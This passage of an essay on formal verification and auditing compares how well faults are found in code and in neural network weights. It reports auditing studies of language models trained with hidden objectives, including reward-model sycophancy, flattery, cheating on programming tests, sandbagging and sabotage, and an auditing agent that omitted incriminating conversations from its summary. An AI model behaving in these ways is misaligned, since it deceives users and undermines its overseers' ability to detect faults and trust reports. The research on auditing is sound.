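The guarantee is still narrow. It assumes a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a simplified description of both Linux and the RISC-V processor, according to EconoTimes. It covers only the tested entry points and doesn't rule out other bugs in the libraries. It also doesn't show that a library gives the right answers, so an image decoder could satisfy it by returning a blank image for every photograph without crashing.

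Attempting the proofs was useful in itself, because a proof can't succeed where the code has a fault. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

In November, Google DeepMind announced a similar project on the messaging app Signal. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that AI agents wrote over three million lines of proof in the language Lean, verifying the app's core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the figure at 6.5 million lines and adds that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one conversations, not Signal's whole library.

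People wrote these libraries and intended them to be memory-safe, so other programs, including learned ones, may not be as easy to verify. The results probably carry over fairly well to code from a language model, which tends to resemble human code. They are much weaker evidence about a random-looking circuit or the 2,000-line ranking program extracted from a transformer, either of which may give right answers for no reason that a proof could follow.

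### What verifiers can do with networks

A verifier for neural networks usually starts by calculating the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, and a tiny network computes

output = relu(x) − relu(x − 0.2)

We want to prove that the output, which is the first term minus the second, never exceeds 0.5. The first term lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.8. If we treat the terms as independent, the output could be as high as 1 − 0 = 1, so the proof fails. But both terms depend on the same x, so the first can't be 1 while the second is 0. TerpreT's interpreter also wrongly treats values as independent when it adds a register to itself.

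The verifier then splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the second relu is active. If x is at most 0.2, that term is 0 and the output is at most 0.2. If x is above 0.2, the output is x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each neuron whose state is uncertain can double the number of cases. The networks in a well-known benchmark, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, have 300 such neurons each, giving up to 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. Verifiers avoid most of these by tightening the ranges of possible neuron values. They can handle much larger networks if the property concerns only small changes to one input, because most neurons then stay on or off throughout. Such a proof can show that a network still recognizes the stop sign in a particular photograph when the pixels change slightly, but it doesn't cover other photographs.

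Understanding a network can make proofs about it shorter. *Compact Proofs* (Gibson, Gross and colleagues, 2024) proposes turning explanations of how a network works into formal proofs, and using the length of the proofs to measure how good the explanations are. For a small network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, running it on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists would prove exactly how accurate it is without anyone understanding it. Someone who knew how the network compared numbers could cover many lists in one step, but the shorter proof might guarantee a lower accuracy. Research of this kind has used very small transformers. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, and nobody has an explanation complete enough to replace that testing.

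For now, proof works far better for ordinary code than for networks. The two kinds of proof can also apply to different parts of one system. For example, a proof that the software multiplying a language model's weights never makes a memory error would not show anything about what the model will output.

### Stating what to prove

A proof needs an exact statement of the property, called a specification. "No memory error" can be specified using only terms that refer to something in the machine: for every input and at every step, each address that the program reads or writes lies within the memory set aside for it.

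Even a simple specification can leave out a necessary requirement. A specification for a sorting program must require that the output be in ascending order and contain the same items as the input. If it requires only ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Language models can help write specifications when the task is small and well defined. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, tested Claude Code on CLEVER, a benchmark of programming problems in Lean, and judged its specifications "arguably valid" for 98.8% of the problems. Someone still had to judge them, because a proof checker can't determine whether a specification matches what people intended.

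In larger software, the rules are often unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a shop's website might refund the same order twice without crashing. A proof would catch this only if someone had thought to specify that an order must not be refunded twice.

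"Does not deceive" is even harder to define. A system that "never states anything that contradicts the facts in its memory" could still mislead people. Asked whether a used car had been in an accident, it could answer truthfully that the car passed an inspection last week. The rule would also forbid writing a novel. A better definition would have to refer to what the listener will come to believe and whether the system is trying to cause that belief, and nobody knows how to express either as a condition on a computer's memory.

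Explicit programs do have the advantage of being easier to write specifications for. A specification can refer to a program's named variables, as in "never drive forward while red_light is true". A specification for a network can usually refer only to its inputs and outputs, and there is no exact description of every image that contains a red light. But if a network sets red_light, the proof can't rule out reasoning shortcuts, in which the program fits its training data even though red_light doesn't track red lights.

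Two recent essays by people who work on verification argue that specification is now the main obstacle. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a language model's translation of a piece of software into Lean, work that led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They welcome the result but point out that a proof about such a translation covers only the translation and the properties chosen for it. They are correct, though their employer has an interest in the point because it sells verification services.

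Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have verified. The phrase used to be fairly safe because experts spent years on each proof and staked their reputations on it being worthwhile, although even the systems they verified had bugs. Now that language models produce proofs in bulk, a trivial property can come with an equally impressive proof. Keles also argues that the closer software gets to its users, the less sense it makes to speak of correctness at all, because a good user interface can't be defined by exact rules the way a database can.

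### Can proof make AI safe?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson replies that people should be extremely sceptical of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson objects especially to the idea of proving that a drone or a DNA synthesis machine will behave well in the physical world.

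A proof could establish that a DNA synthesis machine's software refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers. It would be harder to prove that the machine never makes anything harmful, because that would require an exact description of which sequences are harmful, and nobody fully understands the biology that determines this. The proof would also assume that the machine's parts work as described and that nobody has tampered with them.

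Much of the traditional scepticism about formal verification concerned the labour involved, so the defenders' case is stronger now that language models have written proofs for 123 libraries in weeks. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how long it took to find or whether a person could have found it. If AI keeps reducing the labour, people will be able to demand proofs for far more software than they do today, though this won't help them define what counts as harmful DNA.

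Proof looks most promising for the digital barriers around an AI system, because these have exact specifications even if the system inside them doesn't. Engineers could try to prove that no order reaches the DNA machine without valid digital signatures from two people, whatever the AI does. The proof would not need to describe the AI's weights or goals, but it would not prevent the AI from persuading two people to sign.

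## Do auditors find more faults in code than in weights?

A proof settles only the questions that someone has stated exactly. Auditors have to search for other faults, and the case for explicit programs depends on their finding more in code than in weights. Researchers have measured how many faults auditors find in each by giving them systems with known faults.

### How many known flaws reviewers find

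People can read code and still miss its flaws. In a 2013 experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and more experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect a reviewer's readiness to report flaws.

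In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws: it could write passwords to a log file, and it used an outdated algorithm to protect them. The researchers asked 33 developers for an ordinary review and told the other 117 to look for security problems.

| Instructions | Found the log flaw | Found the outdated algorithm |
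|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 46% | 62% |

Across the two flaws, the detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, about a 4.5-fold increase. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made detection eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Many of the 117 also had a security checklist, which made no significant difference, even when every item was relevant to this code.

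These were good conditions for a reviewer. The code was short and self-contained, and the 117 knew what kind of fault to look for, yet each flaw was missed by more than a third of them. An auditor looking for a fault that nobody expects is more like the other 33.

Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they missed flaws independently. Many participants blamed their misses on a lack of knowledge, and colleagues may well share the same gaps. If misses were independent, at least one of three security-minded reviewers would catch the log flaw 1 − 0.54³ = 84% of the time.

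### Who still reads the code?

AI can do some of this work, as Claude did when it verified 123 software libraries. But the bugs it found don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many are left.

Older evidence on whether AI helps human reviewers is less encouraging. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) reports an experiment in which programmers without a language model solved more debugging tasks correctly than those with one. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw patches suggested by AI. Neither result measures the share of known faults that a reviewer catches, and language models have improved a great deal since.

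AI also produces far more code for people to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the number of proposed changes had grown 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review.

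| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but only weak evidence about hidden faults, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. He et al. also warn that the measure misses many defects.

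*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public AI research code from 224 organisations. About 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use were reviewed by someone other than the person who wrote them. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears after weighting by contributor. For accounts the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic coding tools were in use.

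A rough calculation suggests that what reviewers look for matters more than how many changes they see. If an ordinary reviewer catches 21% of flaws like the outdated algorithm, cutting human review from 89% of changes to 68% lowers the share of these flaws that people catch from 19% to 14%. If the remaining reviewers looked for security problems and caught 62%, the share would rise to 42%. These estimates generously assume that people who approve a change without comment read it as carefully as the participants in the experiment did.

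### Searching a language model for hidden behaviour

The best-known test on weights is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Language models are often trained using scores from a second model, called a reward model, which imitates human judgements. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users would not want it. For instance, it put chocolate in recipes where chocolate didn't belong. There were 52 such behaviours, all based on fictional findings about reward models.

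Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The first two could use sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into thousands of features. People can interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours to the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 31 |
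| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Failed after more than 70 |

Three of the four teams succeeded, but the decisive evidence was in the training data, not the weights. About one in every 10,000 pretraining documents the teams received described the fictional findings, and all three successful teams found some of these documents. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. Team 1's researcher found the documents through a feature about biased reward models, but Marks and colleagues later showed that an ordinary search by meaning could have found them too. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving auditors the training data than for giving them the weights. With only four teams of different sizes, it can't rank the tools precisely.

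Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test repeatable in *AuditBench* by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country's interests. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

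The most useful tools let the agent prompt the model to continue raw text, write the user's next message, or continue an answer that the agent had started. These tools did no better than ordinary chat on their own, but they worked when a helper model wrote many varied prompts for them.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | 58.0% |
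| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing a supplied opening, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter the network's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the group of models that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with stronger training in secrecy. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

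Part of the problem was that the agent did not use the evidence its tools gave it. When it audited a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed it features about programming problems, but the agent asked general questions and missed the cheating. On a model biased against AI regulation, the sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful audits from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, while two of the prompting tools with a helper reached 15 in 16. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, so a newer agent might make better use of the same evidence.

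Every model in AuditBench has something to find, so its scores don't measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did measure them, by giving auditors five models, two of which performed below their real ability on some tests. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that performed normally. After another 80 hours with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 they would average by tossing a coin for each model.

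Auditing worked much better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A researcher working with an automated auditing agent had two hours to examine the results for five models, three of which sabotaged their developer's work. The researcher classified all five correctly, but the agent alone reported only one of the three saboteurs. It had also collected incriminating conversations with the other two, but left them out of its summary of about 2,100 conversations. The three models were not trained to hide their sabotage, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier game.

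### A network with most of its connections removed

None of these auditors tried to read the weights one by one, which would be hopeless in an ordinary language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make this possible by training small language models on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. After every training step, their method sets all but the largest weights in each table of weights to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100% and gradually shrinks, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread one idea across many neurons.

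A pruning method much like the one that shortens D-RASP programs found the part of the network that does a particular task. It froze the unneeded parts at their average values, and the parts still active form a circuit. Across 20 simple tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

One circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is above a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, so the circuit treats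 it as a simple list.

Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the complete network. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. In this case, reading weights revealed a fault that no test had been designed to find, which is what people hope reading code will do. The work took about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple.

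The method makes models much less capable. In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger improves both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep it readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. AuditBench's main models have 70 billion weights. The researchers describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They have also tried training a sparse network to mirror an existing ordinary one, but those results are preliminary.

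The circuits also may not show what the network really does. A researcher who repeated the work in February 2026, with models trained on short stories, also found smaller circuits in most cases. The researcher then pruned for a nonsense task, in which the network had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". This produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was over 95% accurate, although the network had no reason to have learned this rule. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about ten parts.

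Another test used sentences like "When Mia fell over, Peter helped ...", where the answer is "her". A network could get this right by using the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Both methods work when the names differ in gender, as they always did in the pruning examples, but only the first works when both are women's names. The full network was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, but many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong on them. An auditor who read one of those circuits would have described a mistake that the full network usually doesn't make.

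This criticism applies to the pruning method, not to sparse training itself. The replication also replaced frozen parts with zero, while the original used their average. The researcher later thought that using zero might have made the circuits less faithful.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to explain single weights rather than circuits. They removed a weight, recorded where the network's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function to identify those places. To test the function, they put the weight back only in the places it picked out.

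Suppose removing a weight raises the network's error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only in the places in the text that the description covers cuts the increase to 0.002, those places account for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves an increase of 0.009, the other places account for 10%. The researchers required at least 75% for the described places and at most 25% for the rest, so this description meets both thresholds. They also rejected any description that covered more than half of the text.

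| Network | Non-zero weights with a description that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse network | 15.0% |
| Sparse network trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary network trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

These are the strictest figures, and the paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31%. Sparse training helps, but even in the best network about 85% of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Unlike a program listing, the descriptions also show only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

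### Which advantages survive in learned code?

Auditors of ordinary software do much more than read it. One of their most useful resources is the version history, which lets them review each change separately. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical change was 61 lines long by April 2026, while the whole codebase had about 6.5 million lines. At the earlier rate of 200 lines an hour, an auditor would need about 18 minutes to read the typical change and 18 years to read the whole codebase.

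Code from a language model can keep this advantage if the model makes small changes and explains them, although the explanation comes from the same system as the code. Programs learned by gradient descent mostly lose it. Retraining a logic gate network can change any of its gates at once, with no record of the reasons.

Tests also lose some of their value. Anyone can test a complete program by running it, but they can test a neural network that way too. With code, people can also test one part alone, provided they know what that part is for. A function that sorts a list is easy to test, but nobody has stated what each part of the 2,000-line ranking program should do.

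Whether local edits can repair a program also depends on its structure. Baugh and colleagues could repair their corridor agent by rewriting a few rules because each rule had a clear effect. In the ranking program, many components add to the score for each answer, so changing one to correct a mistake could easily cause other mistakes.

Like ordinary code, a learned program that makes no random choices gives the same result every time it runs on the same input, so an auditor can reproduce a fault and work backwards from it. Neural networks can behave this way too, but graphics processors sometimes add numbers in a different order, and the tiny rounding differences can occasionally change a language model's next word.

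Weights also have advantages for auditors. An auditor can record any neuron's activity, change it partway through a run and see how the output changes. A programmer can do the same to a variable with a debugger, but first has to decide which variable to look at. In a network, gradients show how sensitive an answer is to every internal value at once, even if the auditor doesn't yet understand the network's structure. AuditBench's results suggest that making such measurements is easier than using them to reach a correct diagnosis.

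Auditors can use both sets of tools on a program learned by gradient descent, because training also leaves behind the relaxed version with its adjustable weights. An auditor could use gradients to look for suspicious behaviour in the relaxed version, then check whether the final code behaves the same way. The check is necessary because rounding may have removed the fault or introduced a new one.

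### Giving auditors the same system in both forms

The 46% and 62% from the security reviews can't be meaningfully compared with AuditBench's best score of 58%, because the experiments have too little in common.

| | Braz and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| System | 160 lines of Java | 70 billion weights |
| Fault | A familiar mistake in particular lines | A tendency that affects many answers |
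| Auditor | One developer | An AI agent with ten guesses |
| Knew what kind of fault to expect | Most did | No |

Comparisons within each experiment are more reliable. Reviewers found far more in the same code when they were told to look for security problems, and the teams with training data succeeded while the team without it failed. None of the experiments described here gave auditors the same system as both code and weights, so they can't show which form makes faults easier to find.

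An experiment could do this with Friedman and colleagues' Transformer Programs, which already exist in both forms. Tracr, a tool that compiles a program written by a person into a transformer's weights, could supply more. The experiment could run like this:

1. One team collects 60 small programs, half learned and half written by people, and puts a fault in half of each group.
2. The team produces both forms of every program and checks that they give the same answers, including on the inputs that trigger the fault.
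3. Each auditor receives a program as code, as weights, or as a sealed system that they can only run. Nobody sees the same program twice, and everyone has the same time and the same AI assistance.
4. The auditors say whether there is a fault, describe it, and predict the program's answers to new inputs.

The sealed systems show how many faults auditors can find by testing alone, so any improvement on that result must come from seeing inside. The programs without faults show how often auditors raise false alarms. The learned programs are included because code written by people has sensible names and a tidy structure. If auditors do better with code than with weights only when a person wrote the code, the advantage comes from those names and that structure rather than from the notation.

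Such an experiment would need about 90 audits of each form to tell a detection rate of 50% from one of 70%, with the usual 80% chance of finding the difference at the 5% significance level. That would be a lot of work for human experts but easy with AI auditors, since AuditBench ran 896 audits for each set of tools. Repeated audits of one program tend to succeed or fail together, though, so the researchers would still need a good variety of programs.

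For a fair comparison, the auditors would also have to be competent at auditing weights. They could practise on a public copy of Marks and colleagues' model, released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

The main limitation is that the programs that convert exactly are tiny compared with a language model. Repeating the experiment with programs of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lines would at least show whether any advantage for code grows or shrinks with length.
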